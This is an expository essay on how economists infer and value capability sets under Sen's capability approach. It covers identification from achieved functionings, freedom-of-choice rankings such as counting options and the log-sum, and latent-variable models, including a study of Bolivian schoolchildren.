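# Measuring capability sets from achieved functionings

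## Functionings, capability sets and why the sets cannot be observed

The capability approach is a framework in welfare economics and political philosophy for judging how well off people are. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen introduced it in 1979 and developed it over the following decade, and the United Nations Development Programme has since used it widely in its work on poverty. Sen proposed looking at what a person is able to do and be, for example whether she can feed herself properly, get around and take part in the life of her town. Income matters because it helps with these things, and happiness matters too, but neither is a substitute for them.

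A capability set includes everything a person is able to do or be, but surveys, censuses and medical records hold what people did and leave out the options they didn't take. Having a job shows that a person could get one, but a person without a job may have looked for years or may not want one. Economists who want to measure capability therefore have to infer the missing options from other information, and how far they can do so is an open question.

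### Equality of what?

Most theories of justice demand that people be equal in something. In *Equality of What?*, Sen (1979) asked what that should be. One candidate was utility, meaning happiness or the satisfaction of desires. The philosopher John Rawls proposed another, "primary goods", which are income, wealth, liberties, opportunities and other all-purpose means that any rational person would want.

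Sen considered a man with a physical disability that is expensive to relieve. The man has the same income and rights as everyone else, so a theory that compares people's primary goods would not treat him as worse off. A utilitarian, who wants the largest total of happiness, would spend the money on people who gain more happiness from it. Someone who wants happiness to be equal would help him if he were miserable, but not if a sunny temperament or low aspirations made him as content as his neighbours. He then has no claim to help under any of these theories, although he still cannot move about. Sen concluded that the theories leave out "basic capabilities", such as the ability to move about, to meet one's nutritional needs or to be clothed and sheltered. His argument rests on this case, so it is only as strong as the reader's conviction that the contented man is owed something. Sen did not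 claim that capability was the whole of morality or that utility counted for nothing.

Six years later Sen (1985), in *The Standard of Living*, applied the same reasoning to income. In his example, A and B are both poor. A earns more and eats more than B, but has a faster metabolism and a parasitic disease, and so is more undernourished. Sen thought it plain that A, though richer, does not have the higher standard of living. Reported happiness fails as a measure for a different reason, because people come to terms with their circumstances. Someone poor, overworked and ill may learn to be satisfied, and may stop wanting what she has no hope of getting. Later writers call this an adaptive preference, meaning one that has adjusted to the options a person believes she has.

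A's parasites are an example of a conversion factor, a feature of a person or her surroundings that affects how well she can turn resources into a way of living. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach* includes among these factors bodily differences such as age, illness and pregnancy, local conditions such as climate and pollution, and social conditions such as public education and relations between classes. Sen (1987) pointed out in *Freedom of Choice* that two people with identical bicycles may differ greatly in how far they can travel if one of them is disabled. Social custom can also be a conversion factor. Sen took from Adam Smith the example of appearing in public without shame, which requires more expensive clothes in a rich society than in a poor one.

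### The formal definitions

A functioning is something a person does or is, such as being well nourished or travelling to work. An achieved functioning is one she actually has. Her capability set is the collection of all the combinations of functionings she could achieve, from which she realises one. (Sen's later writings also speak of separate "capabilities", for literacy or health, say, which are abilities in one area of life.)

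Saith (2001), in *Capabilities*, illustrates the terms with a person who owns a sack of rice and a bicycle. The rice provides nutrition and the bicycle provides transport. If she rides the bicycle, she burns energy and ends up moderately nourished and transported. If she doesn't ride it, she is well nourished but stays where she is. If she has no other goods and no other way of using these, her capability set contains exactly these two outcomes, and an observer sees only one of them on any given day.

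Sen put this into symbols in his 1985 book *Commodities and Capabilities*. In the version that Schokkaert, in *The capabilities approach*, sets out, with the subscripts for each person dropped, achieved functionings are

b = f(c(x))

and the capability set is

Q(X) = { b : b = f(c(x)) for some x in X and some f in F }.

The first line starts with x, the goods a person has. The function c turns goods into their useful characteristics, such as rice into calories, and is the same for everybody. The function f describes one way this person can use those characteristics, given her body and surroundings, and b is the resulting list of functionings. The second line lets the goods and their use vary. X contains every bundle of goods she could have had, F contains every way she could use them, and Q(X) is the set of all the resulting lists. Conversion factors have no symbol of their own, but they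 are why F differs from one person to the next.

| Symbol | Meaning | Can a researcher observe it? |
|---|---|---|
| x | The goods the person has | Partly: surveys often stop at the household, and clean air or safety has no price |
| c | What the goods offer anyone | Largely: a laboratory can measure the calories in rice |
| f | The use she made of them | At one point only: what went in and what came out |
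| b | Her achieved functionings | In principle, though body weight is easier than freedom from shame |
| X | The bundles she could have had | Partly: income and prices give an approximation |
| F | The uses open to her | No |
| Q(X) | Her capability set | No, apart from the one member she realised |

X is easier to infer than F. Economists routinely use a consumer's income and prices to work out what she could have bought. They assume that the shops would have served her, which is usually a modest assumption, though they may miss credit, gifts or rationing. No comparable method exists for F, which depends on how her body would have responded to food she did not eat, on skills she may never have tried, and on what her family and neighbours would have allowed.

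These are all counterfactual, because they concern what would have happened under a choice or condition that did not occur. Sen had used the distinction between the counterfactual and the observable in 1979 for another purpose. He noted that marginal utility is counterfactual, since it is the extra happiness a person would get from a unit of income she does not have, while total utility can be observed. Achieved functionings can also be observed, but every member of a capability set except the realised one is counterfactual.

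### Three people on 1,200 calories

In Sen's best-known illustration, two people are equally undernourished, one because she is very poor and the other because he is fasting for religious reasons. A third person, who cannot eat because of illness, helps to show which part of the formula captures the difference.

Suppose three adults of the same age and build each eat 1,200 calories a day, well below what they need. The first cannot afford more food. The second can, but is fasting. The third can also afford more, but has a gut disease and vomits anything beyond that amount. A second functioning is visiting relatives in another town. None of the three went this month, although the third is well enough to travel. A survey team that weighs them, logs their meals and asks where they have been will record all three as undernourished and at home.

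| Person | What limits her | Capability set |
|---|---|---|
| Poor | X: no affordable bundle has more food in it, or a train fare | Undernourished at home |
| Fasting | Nothing | Undernourished or well nourished, at home or visiting (four combinations) |
| Ill | F: no way of using more food would nourish her | Undernourished at home; undernourished and visiting |

Two of the three people face a restriction, which is anything that removes an option from a person's capability set. The fasting person has a preference, meaning that she ranks fasting above her other options. The distinction matters for deciding how to help, because money would enlarge the first person's capability set but would not improve the third person's nutrition, which needs treatment. The fasting person needs neither money nor treatment.

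Better records would help to separate them. The team could identify the poor person from bank statements and the ill one from medical files, leaving the person who is fasting. But this elimination works only if the team has thought of every restriction. A fourth woman might be healthy and live in a prosperous household, but have in-laws who decide what she eats. On income and medical records she would look the same as the person who is fasting, and if she has grown used to the arrangement, she may describe it as her own choice. Sen raised a related problem when he complained that figures on family income and consumption give little help in studying bias against women in India, partly because they do not show how much each family member eats.

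Econometricians call the underlying question identification. A quantity is identified if ideal data, together with the stated assumptions, would fix a single value for it. More and better data will help a researcher whose sample is small or whose instruments are poor, but even perfect data of the same kind could not settle the value of a quantity that is not identified.

Capability sets fail this test when the data consist only of achievements. The example has four conceivable combinations of nourishment and travel. The person's set must include the combination she achieved, but it may or may not include each of the other three, which leaves eight possible sets. Surveying a million people instead of three would still leave eight possible sets for each person. Saith makes the general point in a footnote that people with different capability sets can end up with the same functionings, and people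 with the same set can end up with different ones.

Only further information or an assumption will narrow the eight down. For instance, one could assume that everyone who is able to eat well does so. All three people would then count as restricted, which would be wrong for the one who is fasting. Saith describes two more careful methods. Researchers can ask people about hypothetical choices, though the answers are likely to be less reliable than reports of real ones. Or they can infer the set from behaviour, using a model of how likely people with a given capability are to act on it. The result then depends heavily on the model. Someone with the capability for political action will probably, but not certainly, join a group or write to a newspaper, and the probability depends on her education and the regime she lives under.

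### What is in the set, and what it is worth

Finding out what a capability set contains is a factual task, however difficult. Even with a complete and accurate list of the contents, a researcher would still have to judge separately how much the set is worth.

Economists have often conflated a person's freedom with her well-being. In standard consumer theory, a person who loses every option except her favourite is no worse off, because she would have picked the favourite anyway. Sen observed in the 1987 lecture that people then conclude that her freedom has not changed either, which he called a non sequitur. She has fewer options, and whether that loss affects her well-being is a separate question on which reasonable people differ.

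Much of the theoretical literature deals only with how much a capability set is worth. Fayard, Pirlot and Tsoukiàs (2025), in *On compromising freedom of choice and subjective value*, start from a set whose members are already known and look for a sensible way to score it. They argue that counting the options is not enough, since ten ways of walking to work may offer less real choice than one way of walking and one of cycling. Their measure has an adjustable function that determines how much weight the score gives to the best options relative to the lesser ones. This is useful, but it does not solve the measurement problem, which is to find out what the set contains.

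The confusion does most harm when a rule for valuing capability sets makes observing them seem unnecessary. If a set is worth exactly as much as its best member (elementary evaluation), and people always choose that member, then the achieved functioning gives the value of the whole set, and researchers don't need to observe the other options. Both conditions are doubtful. The first implies that removing every other option would not reduce the set's value. As for the second, Saith notes, following Sen, that people often choose out of obligation to others and not for their own good.

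### Sen on what to do in practice

Sen knew that his approach needed more information than the statistics could provide. In the second of his 1985 lectures, he described a conflict between relevance, which requires an assessment to take in the full complexity of how people live, and usability, which limits the information it can demand. He preferred a rough answer about people's lives to an exact one about national income, but he conceded a good deal to usability. He thought it was "to a great extent" right to judge living standards by functionings, although a person who would choose life A in any case may still lose something when B, C and D disappear. He also suggested using "refined functionings", which are described more richly so that fasting and starving count as different things to do. This includes freedom in the description, but an assessor still has to find out whether a hungry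 person is fasting or starving.

Saith argues that comparing capability sets would be ideal, but the counterfactual information needed is so hard to get that empirical work usually compares the functionings people chose.

Sen himself used achieved functionings as evidence about capability. In his 1987 lecture, he compared income and life expectancy in several developing countries in 1984. South Africa had a national product of $2,340 per head and a life expectancy of 54 years, while China had $310 and 69 years, and Sri Lanka had $360 and 70 years. Sen acknowledged that life expectancy measures achievement and not freedom as such, but he treated it as evidence about freedom because the option of living longer is "typically grabbed by each individual". Life expectancy is also a component of the Human Development Index, the best-known application of the capability approach.

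The inference rests on the assumption that almost everyone who can avoid an early death does so. This is easy to accept, because a life expectancy of 54 is very unlikely to reflect a widespread preference for dying early. The same assumption is slightly harder to accept for adequate nutrition, since some people fast. There is little reason to make it for paid work, travel or political activity, because many people who have every opportunity to do these things prefer not to.

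## What theory says about inferring and valuing a set of options

If a woman visits her relatives in another town, that visit was in her capability set, but the trip alone doesn't show what else was. To infer her other options, a researcher has to make assumptions about which options go together or about what she wanted.

The weakest assumption is that anyone who does a lot could also have done less. Andreassen and Di Tommaso (2018), in *Estimating capabilities with random scale models*, rely on it to study Italian women's freedom of movement. They place each woman at one of three levels according to how many activities she takes part in. They also assume three possible capability sets, each larger one containing the smaller ones. A woman at the top level must then have the largest set, while a woman at the lowest level could have any of the three.

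Eight capability sets are compatible with what the three people who eat 1,200 calories a day and stay at home achieved. If anyone who can be well nourished can also go hungry, and anyone who can travel can also stay at home, three of the eight are ruled out because they contain "well nourished and visiting" but lack at least one lesser combination. Five remain, including the sets of the poor person, the ill person and the person who is fasting. If the survey team had met a well-nourished person at her relatives' house, the same assumption would have established that she had all four combinations. Researchers therefore learn most from this assumption about people who are already doing well. The assumption can also be false, since a mother whose wages feed her family may be able to work forty hours a week but not ten.

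Assumptions about what people want allow stronger inferences. Suppose a researcher knows how a person ranks the four combinations, and knows that she always chooses the highest-ranked one available. Any combination she ranks above her actual choice must then have been unavailable to her. If she is undernourished at home and ranks that combination last, she had no other option, but if she ranks it first, the observation rules nothing out. However, economists usually infer preferences from choices among known options, and here the options are unknown. Schokkaert also calls it "heroic" to assume that personal well-being alone motivates choice.

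### Valuing a set by its best option

Elementary evaluation, which Sen described in 1985, would let a researcher read the value of a set from the achieved functioning alone, provided that people always choose their best option. The formula is:

V(Q) = the largest v(b) among all b in Q,

where v(b) is the value of a combination of functionings b.

In *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, Foster (2010) illustrates a drawback of elementary evaluation with Jill, a new graduate who would most like to be a civil engineer. Under this method, she is equally well placed whether she chooses civil engineering from many attractive careers or has no other career open to her. Sen saw this problem when he described the method. Schokkaert adds that if one set ranks above another because its best option is slightly better, that option on its own also ranks above the whole of the other set.

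Elementary evaluation also fails to distinguish the cases that prompted Sen to look beyond achievements. If a researcher values functionings the same way for everybody and takes each person's achievement as her best option, the sets of the poor, ill and fasting people all get the same value. The researcher could instead use each person's own ranking, on which keeping a fast may be worth more than a full meal. But this requires finding out who is fasting, which the method was supposed to make unnecessary.

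### Counting the options

If unchosen options matter, one could simply count them. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, proved that three plausible-looking axioms leave no other way of ranking sets by the freedom they offer:

- Indifference between no-choice situations: any two sets with a single option each offer the same freedom.
- Strict monotonicity: two different options offer more freedom than either of them alone.
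- Independence: adding the same new option to two sets, or removing it from both, does not change how they rank.

Take four different options a, b, c and d. The sets {a} and {c} offer the same freedom because neither involves a choice. By independence, adding b to both preserves this, so {a, b} and {b, c} offer the same freedom. Similarly, {b} and {d} offer the same freedom, and adding c to both shows that {b, c} and {c, d} do too. So {a, b} and {c, d} offer the same freedom, and since the options were chosen arbitrarily, all pairs do. Repeating the steps gives the same result for sets of any larger size. Strict monotonicity then puts the sizes in order. The pair {a, b} offers more freedom than {a}, so by independence {a, b, c} offers more than {a, c}, and therefore more than every other pair.

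Pattanaik and Xu themselves called counting a "naive principle". Foster weakened their axioms one at a time to find which was responsible for it. If adding an option is only required not to reduce freedom, the only new ranking allowed is one that treats all sets as equal. If independence applies only when options are added, and not when they are removed, a ranking may also count options up to some limit, say five, and ignore the rest. The quality of the options still makes no difference under either change. Foster concluded that the key axiom is indifference between no-choice situations.

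Sen attacked the same axiom in his 1990 reply. He compared two cases in which a person wants to walk home from the office. In the first she may only walk, and in the second she may only hop on one leg. She has one option in each case, so under the axiom she is equally free in both. Sen found this absurd because she would much rather walk.

The reply is convincing, but it makes measurement harder. Once the quality of options matters, someone has to judge it. Schokkaert suggests that the standard could be the preferences the person has now, those she may come to have, or those a reasonable person could have in her position, and he regards the choice as unsettled. Counting options avoids that dispute, and Foster points out that a researcher with no information about preferences has little else to go on. The only safer rule is that a set offers at least as much freedom as any set it contains,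 but most pairs of sets cannot be compared this way because neither contains the other.

Counting also requires the most data, because the researcher must identify every option in the set, including those nobody in the survey took. Elementary evaluation requires identifying only one.

Fayard and colleagues (2025) deal with hopping differently. They assume that more of every functioning is better, and they disregard any option that another option in the set matches or beats on every functioning. Someone who can walk to work therefore gains nothing from also being able to hop there. This rule removes many trivial options, but it works only if the list of functionings is complete. If the list contains only nourishment and travel, being undernourished is simply worse than being well nourished, and a law that forced religious people to eat would count as taking nothing from them. Adding religious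 observance to the list fixes this, because fasting is then better than eating in one respect, but the researcher has to know about the religious reason beforehand.

### Options a person might want later

A person who does not value choice for its own sake may still care about options she is not taking, because she may not know what she will want. The economist David Kreps analysed this preference for flexibility in 1979, and Foster applies the idea to Jill. A place on a teaching course is of no use to Jill if she is certain to choose engineering, but it may be worth a good deal to her if she is undecided.

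In Foster's version, one set offers at least as much "effective freedom" as another if its best option is at least as good as the other's best under every preference the person might turn out to have. With only one possible preference, this is elementary evaluation. If she might have any preference, a set ranks above another only if it contains everything the other does, because any missing option could be her favourite. Between these extremes, the ranking depends on how much her tastes might vary, and many pairs of sets still can't be ranked.

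Attaching probabilities to the preferences turns the comparison into a number. In the random scale models that economists use for this purpose, the value of an option to a person at a given moment is v plus a random term. The first part is its typical value and the random term covers passing moods and anything else the researcher cannot see. She takes whichever option is best at the time. If the random terms are independent and follow a particular bell-like curve (the extreme value distribution), the value she can expect from her best option is, apart from a constant,

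value of the set = log(sum of exp(v)),

where the sum runs over every option in the set and log is the natural logarithm.

A set with one option of v = 1 has a value of log(exp(1)) = 1.00. Adding a second, equally good option raises this to 1.69, while adding a poor one with v = −3 instead raises it only to 1.02. In the same model, the probability that she picks an option is exp(v) for that option divided by the sum of exp(v) over the whole set. She would choose the equally good second option half the time and the poor one about 1.8 per cent of the time. In general, a new option that she would choose with probability p adds −log(1 − p) to the value of the set, so an option adds more value the more likely she is to choose it.

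Unlike counting, the log-sum ranks walking home above hopping home, as Sen wanted. If walking has v = 1 and hopping has v = −3, a set with only the walk is worth 1 and a set with only the hop is worth −3. Unlike elementary evaluation, the log-sum gives every option some value, so each larger set in Andreassen and Di Tommaso's sequence is worth more than the one before, as they show. Dagsvik (2012), in *Making Sen's capability approach operational*, uses this property to explain why a person may feel less free after losing an option she was not using. She knows that her tastes fluctuate and that she might have wanted it on another occasion. If her tastes were fixed, she would be no worse off as long as her favourite remained.

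Dagsvik also converts the loss of options into money. His capability-adjusted income is the income that would make a person as well off with a standard set of options as she is with her own income and options. Suppose a woman earns €30,000 but does not feel safe going out after dark, so the sum of exp(v) over the activities open to her is half what it would be over the standard set. If every extra €1,000 raises v by 0.1, her missing options are worth log(2)/0.1 thousand euros, or about €6,900, and her adjusted income is roughly €23,100. Policymakers have to choose the standard set, and comparing what options are worth to different people requires ethical assumptions that choice data cannot supply.

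It is debatable whether the log-sum measures freedom or only convenience. An option adds to the log-sum only because a person might use it, so the measure will not satisfy someone who thinks that having a choice is good in itself. It can also overvalue similar options, even if options matter only for their use. If every option has v = 1, ten ways of walking to work have a log-sum of 3.30, while one way of walking and one of cycling have a log-sum of 1.69. Fayard and colleagues raise the same objection to counting options. Here the problem arises because the random terms are assumed to be independent, although a person who is in no mood to walk by the river is probably in no mood to walk by the canal. Dagsvik describes more general models in which similar options share part of their random term, but the researcher then has to decide or estimate which options are similar.

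Adaptive preferences are harder to deal with, because the values of v come from what people choose or say they would choose. Suppose a woman has two options she likes equally, both with v = 1. Losing one lowers the value of her set by 0.69. If she has taught herself over the years not to want that option, so that its v has fallen to −3, the recorded loss is only 0.02. The calculation is correct for her current preferences, but it makes a long-standing restriction look almost harmless.

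Fayard and colleagues give three capability sets for comparing all these rules. Each option has a score between 0 and 10 on each of two functionings, and its value is the sum of the two scores. Set A contains only (10, 3). Set B has eight options running from (1, 8) to (8, 1), each with a value of 9. Set C contains (2, 10) and (5, 5). Their own "compromise" measure adds up all the combinations of scores that some option in the set equals or exceeds on both functionings, weighting each combination depending on its value.

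| Rule | Set A | Set B | Set C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the best option | 13 | 9 | 12 |
| Number of options | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| Log-sum | 13.00 | 11.08 | 12.13 |
| Log-sum with all values divided by ten | 1.30 | 2.98 | 1.80 |
| Compromise measure, weight equal to value | 195 | 204 | 210 |
| Compromise measure, weight equal to value squared | 1,540 | 1,302 | 1,475.8 |

Each of the three sets ranks first under at least one rule, even though their contents are completely known. Part of the disagreement can be seen by comparing the two log-sum rows. Dividing every value by ten has the same effect as making the person's moods ten times as important. When moods hardly matter, the log-sum ranks sets by their best option, and when they matter a great deal, it ranks them by size. Researchers can estimate how erratic people's choices are, so choosing between these two rules is partly a factual question.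 The weight in the compromise measure depends on how much one values having good alternatives relative to having one excellent option, which cannot be settled by surveying behaviour.

### When one person's options depend on another's

All these rules assume that each person has her own set of options. The economist Kaushik Basu questioned this in a 1987 review of Sen's book. Schokkaert explains the objection with a market in which two people exchange two goods. Suppose Ann has ten loaves, Ben has ten apples, and one loaf trades for one apple. They trade until each has five of both. At that price Ann's budget would also cover two loaves and eight apples, so the textbook approach includes this bundle among her options. But Ben keeps five of the ten apples, so she can have eight only if he chooses to keep fewer.

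In a large market the problem nearly disappears, because one shopper has almost no effect on prices or stocks. It remains when people compete for something scarce or need each other's cooperation. Ten unemployed people may all be qualified for the only vacancy in town. Each could get the job if the others did not apply, but at most one will. The job may belong in all ten capability sets, in one or in none, depending on what the researcher assumes the other nine would do.

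Some sociologists have complained that the capability approach is individualistic and overlooks society. Schokkaert thinks this is largely a misunderstanding, since the approach has always treated people's surroundings as one of the things that determine what they can do. Basu raises a more awkward problem about what "could have" means. For a single person, it is reasonable to ask what she could have done if everyone else had behaved the same way. But that answer may be wrong for a policy that affects many people at once. For example, a training course that would get any one of the ten into work will not get all ten into work if there is still only one vacancy.

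Combining the sets of different people produces a similar error. Fayard, Ríos Insua and Tsoukiàs (2024), in *A framework for expected capability sets*, describe a market where Alice and Bob can each afford one basket. A basket holds either two apples and four carrots or four apples and two carrots. If Alice and Bob choose differently, the average is three apples and three carrots. An average capability set for the pair therefore includes three of each, which is a perfectly good description of the community and something neither shopper could buy. (If a stall had only one basket of each kind and both shoppers went to it, Basu's problem would arise as well, because the second to arrive would have to take what the first had left.)

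The same paper applies this to uncertainty. A policy might leave a citizen with one of two capability sets, depending on the weather, with equal probability. In dry weather she can choose (2, 7) or (3, 4), and in wet weather (4, 3) or (7, 2). Averaging (2, 7) and (7, 2) gives (4.5, 4.5), which is out of reach in either weather because none of her four options scores as much as 4.5 on both functionings. The paper proposes an "expected capability set" that excludes any combination out of reach in every state of the world and includes every combination within reach in all of them. The calculation averages outcomes only when one is at least as good as the other on every functioning, and it counts lesser versions of the available options as available. It also requires capability sets that have already been described in full. Researchers who estimate capability from groups of similar people do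 not have such descriptions, and they can easily credit an individual with a mixture of what several others achieved separately.

### Refined functionings

Given these difficulties, one could include the relevant facts about choice in the description of what a person does instead of describing whole sets. Sen's refined functionings do this by counting fasting and starving as different achievements. Another method keeps the existing functionings and adds one for exercising choice over what one eats.

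The economist Marc Fleurbaey has made the fullest case for relying on functionings. According to Schokkaert, he argues that they can capture every aspect of freedom that matters. Freedom of speech, political activity and travel can be included directly in the list of functionings. People's education, income and social relations show whether they have these freedoms in practice or only in law. To assess freedom from avoidable disease, one would look at a person's health, her access to medical care and the public health conditions where she lives.

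Fleurbaey (2006), in *Capabilities, Functionings and Refined Functionings*, also disputes the claim that capability sets contain at least as much information as achievements. A set shows what a person could have done but not which option she took. If two people have identical sets but one ends up healthy and the other ill, an assessment based only on sets would treat them as equals. Fleurbaey prefers to record the set and the achievement together, and calls this combination a refined functioning.

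This matters more the less one trusts people's decisions. Judging people by their sets alone holds them fully responsible for what they choose, which Schokkaert considers harsh because people's ability to make decisions is often limited. It is harsher still over a lifetime, because a mistake made at twenty may leave a person with few options at seventy. Sen's answer is to count only what a person has the "actual ability to achieve", which excludes options she cannot use, perhaps because of her upbringing. This is more humane, but it makes part of the explanation for her choices a feature of her capability set, where it is no easier to observe.

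How much refined functionings help with measurement depends on how much detail they require. If each one includes the whole capability set, as in Fleurbaey's pairs, researchers still have to identify every unobserved option. A less detailed version is more useful. To tell fasting from starving, a researcher only needs to know whether a hungry person could have eaten properly, not everything else she could have done. This also makes Basu's objection less of a problem, since researchers don't have to describe everything the person and her neighbours could do under every combination of each other's choices. Schokkaert finds the approach promising for these reasons, and he notes that the fasting example assumes a researcher can find reliable clues in the person's surroundings.

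The smaller question is still about a counterfactual, however. Education, income and a nearby clinic are achievements or circumstances, so a researcher who takes them as signs of freedom needs to know how they affect what a person can do. Schokkaert thinks that using refined functionings replaces the problem of valuing sets with the problem of explaining how people come to have real choices, and that solving it will take better models of how people choose, estimated from data on individuals.

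## Statistical models that treat capability as a hidden cause of outcomes

Many economists have given up trying to list the options in people's capability sets. Instead, they estimate a single number for how much capability each person has in each area of life, such as education or health. This number is a latent variable, which means that nobody observes it directly and researchers infer it from several indicators they assume it influences. Psychologists infer intelligence from a set of tests in the same way.

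Krishnakumar and Ballon (2008), in *Estimating Basic Capabilities*, explain why capability suits a hidden-cause model. A person's freedom to choose should affect many of the things she achieves, so each of these is a partial measure of it. A solid floor alone is weak evidence that a family can live decently, since a relative may have laid it for free. The evidence is stronger if the home also has enough bedrooms and piped water. The method works only if capability is what these indicators have in common.

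### From factor analysis to structural equations

The simplest version is factor analysis. Suppose a survey scores every household on its floor, its space per person and its water supply. The model for each indicator is

indicator = λ × capability + noise,

where λ, the loading, is the strength of the link between capability and that indicator. If the noise in one indicator has nothing to do with the noise in another, two indicators can be correlated only because capability influences both. With everything in standardised units, their correlation is then the product of their loadings.

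The correlations between the three indicators are enough to work out their loadings. Suppose the correlation is 0.56 between floor and space, 0.48 between floor and water, and 0.42 between space and water. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives 0.64, the square of the floor's loading, so that loading is 0.8. The same calculation gives 0.7 for space and 0.6 for water. A household's capability score is a weighted sum of its three indicators, with more weight on those with larger loadings.

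A score of this kind only summarizes achievements, so the poor person and the fasting person, both undernourished and at home, would get the same score.

The next step is the MIMIC model, short for "multiple indicators, multiple causes". It adds an equation for capability itself:

capability = β × cause + e.

The cause might be income or a school nearby, and e stands for every other influence on capability. The estimate now combines what one would expect from a person's circumstances with what she achieved. If income is one of the causes, the fasting person scores higher than the poor one, which is an improvement. She still scores lower than someone equally rich who eats well, although nothing prevents her from eating.

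Andreassen and Di Tommaso object that capability in such models differs from functioning only by a random component, so the models cannot distinguish two people who have the same functioning but different capability sets. This criticism is right about factor analysis but too strong for models that also include causes of capability. Even those models, however, give identical scores to people who match on both causes and achievements, whatever their options were.

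Structural equation models also let capabilities influence one another. An educated person, for example, may find it easier to stay healthy. *Going Beyond Functionings to Capabilities* (Krishnakumar, 2007) proposed such a model and estimated it on country-level data. In 2008, Krishnakumar and Ballon applied the approach to individual children.

### Schoolchildren in Bolivia

Krishnakumar and Ballon estimated two capabilities, each from three indicators, using a national household survey from 2002. Their sample was 5,313 children aged 7 to 14, all enrolled in primary school.

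| Capability | Indicator | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge (being able to be educated) | Literacy | Whether the child can read and write |
| | Level of education | None, some primary or complete primary |
| | Schooling for age | Years of school completed, divided by years since the age of six |
| Living conditions (being able to be adequately sheltered) | Dwelling | Quality of floor, walls and roof |
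| | Habitability | Crowding, and whether there is a kitchen |
| | Basic services | Sanitation, water and electricity |

A ten-year-old who has completed three years of school, for example, scores 3/(10 − 6), or 75 per cent, on schooling for age. Each of the three housing indicators has a low, a middle and a high category.

In simplified notation, the model has two structural equations,

knowledge = a × living conditions + b × causes + e₁

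living conditions = c × knowledge + d × causes + e₂,

and one measurement equation for each of the six indicators,

indicator = λ × capability + δ × conversion variables + noise.

For literacy, the measurement equation gives an unobserved continuous score, and the child counts as literate if that score is zero or more. Indicators with three categories have two cut-off points.

The causes are mainly things that widen a child's opportunities, such as the number of schools in the municipality, the parents' education and household spending per head. The conversion variables are meant to explain why children with the same capability achieve different things. They include age, sex, siblings, being indigenous, being poor and having a job.

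Capability has no natural unit. If every child's capability doubled and every loading halved, the model would predict the same outcomes. Krishnakumar and Ballon therefore fix the loading of literacy at 1, so that one unit of knowledge capability is the amount that raises the underlying literacy score by one unit. They do the same for living conditions with the dwelling indicator. Coste's *Beyond determinants of health* adapts their framework to 724 people in rural Senegal and instead fixes the variance of each capability at 1. Both conventions set a unit, but neither establishes how high a score has to be before a child counts as able to get an education.

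The model must also be identified. It has 68 unknown parameters, and a standard counting rule requires at least as many distinct variances and correlations in the data. The 6 indicators, 14 causes and 16 conversion variables give 36 × 37/2 = 666 variances and correlations, so the model easily meets this condition. Krishnakumar and Ballon note that the condition is necessary but not sufficient. For instance, separating the effect of knowledge on living conditions from the reverse effect also requires causes that act directly on only one of the two. In the published results, the number of schools acts directly only on knowledge, and household spending only on living conditions. The claim about spending is doubtful, because money also buys schoolbooks and may spare a child from having to work.

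In the estimates, an increase of one standard deviation in knowledge raises living conditions by 0.13 standard deviations, and the same increase in living conditions raises knowledge by 0.08. Household spending has by far the largest effect on living conditions, at 0.46. Krishnakumar and Ballon say the mother's education has the largest effect on knowledge, at 0.17, but their figures for the number of schools (0.20) and the number of classrooms (−0.27) are larger in size. They set the classroom result aside because its unstandardised coefficient is practically zero, but that coefficient measures the effect of one extra classroom in a whole municipality, so it would be tiny in any case. Classrooms are unlikely to reduce children's opportunities. The negative figure probably arises because municipalities with many schools also have many classrooms, so the model cannot separate the two effects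 properly.

The structural equations explain 44.1 per cent of the variation in living-conditions capability and 6.5 per cent of the variation in knowledge capability, as measured by R². The estimated differences in knowledge capability therefore come mostly from factors outside the equation.

Schools and parents may still matter considerably in Bolivia despite this result. The sample leaves out children whom poverty or distance kept out of school altogether, and they are the ones most likely to lack the capability. The school data are also totals for each municipality, so they cannot explain differences between children in the same municipality. Krishnakumar and Ballon attribute the result to the indicators, since two of the three vary too little among these children.

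Their explanation is incomplete. *Structural Equation Modelling*, a University of Zurich teaching guide, points out that latent-variable models separate the error in measuring each indicator from the unexplained variation in the latent variable. Noisy indicators should therefore make the estimates less precise without lowering R² in this way. The low figure suggests that literacy, level of education and schooling for age share some influence that the equation leaves out. This could be an unrecorded restriction, such as illness or a frequently absent teacher, but it could also be the child's aptitude or the family's interest in schooling.

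The equation for living conditions is more convincing. It has a higher R², and scores rise with household spending up to about 200 bolivianos per person a month, close to the poverty line, and then level off. This pattern is what we would expect if poor families could not afford better housing while richer ones mostly had what they needed. But spending is partly a choice, since a family that prefers to save will spend less.

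Krishnakumar and Ballon also report that the model as a whole fits reasonably well. The RMSEA, a common measure of error, is 0.033, and values under 0.06 are usually acceptable. Two other indices, for which the usual minimum is 0.95, are 0.968 and 0.944, so the second falls slightly short. All three measure how closely the model reproduces the correlations in the data, so they can't show whether the hidden cause of those correlations is capability.

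### When families share a preference

The researcher has to decide what a latent variable means. *Measurement That Matches Theory* (2021), which covers a related family of models, explains that the estimation places each person at the position that best predicts her answers. It proposes that researchers specify what every dimension means before the analysis. This is good practice, but a researcher with the wrong theory will mislabel the dimension from the start.

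In one hypothetical town, every family wants a solid floor, enough rooms and piped water, but half cannot afford them. In another, every family can afford them, but half would rather put the money into land and livestock. Each family scores +1 if it has the money, in the first town, or the taste for good housing, in the second, and −1 otherwise. Each of the three housing indicators equals this score plus its own independent noise, with a variance of 1.

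| | Town where money differs | Town where tastes differ |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between any two indicators | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Loading of each indicator | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Families with low "capability" on average | Half | Half |
| Families unable to live in good housing | Half | None |

Factor analysis gives the same results in both towns and fits equally well. In the town where tastes differ, all families have the same housing options, yet those that prefer livestock tend to get low capability scores. A larger sample would not correct this, and neither would adding indicators that the same preference affects. Adding roof quality and electricity, for example, would make the scores more precise, but they still would not measure capability.

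The problem arises only with preferences that several indicators share. If some people like tiled floors and others like large kitchens, and these tastes are unrelated, they count as noise and largely cancel out. The usual checks on a set of indicators cannot detect a shared preference, because it produces the same agreement between indicators that the checks measure. Coste reports values between 0.81 and 0.87 for Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how consistent a set of indicators are with one another, and treats anything above 0.8 as good. One of that study's indicators of access to healthcare is whether "not wanting to go alone" is a problem. A woman who says it is may fear the road, be following a custom, or just prefer company.

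Adding causes of capability, such as income, to the model offers some protection against mistaking differences in taste for differences in capability. Income would predict the score where families differ in money but not where they differ only in tastes, so a researcher who found that income explained nothing would have good reason to doubt that the score measures capability. But families in real towns differ in both, and richer or better-educated families may also care more about the outcome, so income could predict the score partly because of tastes.

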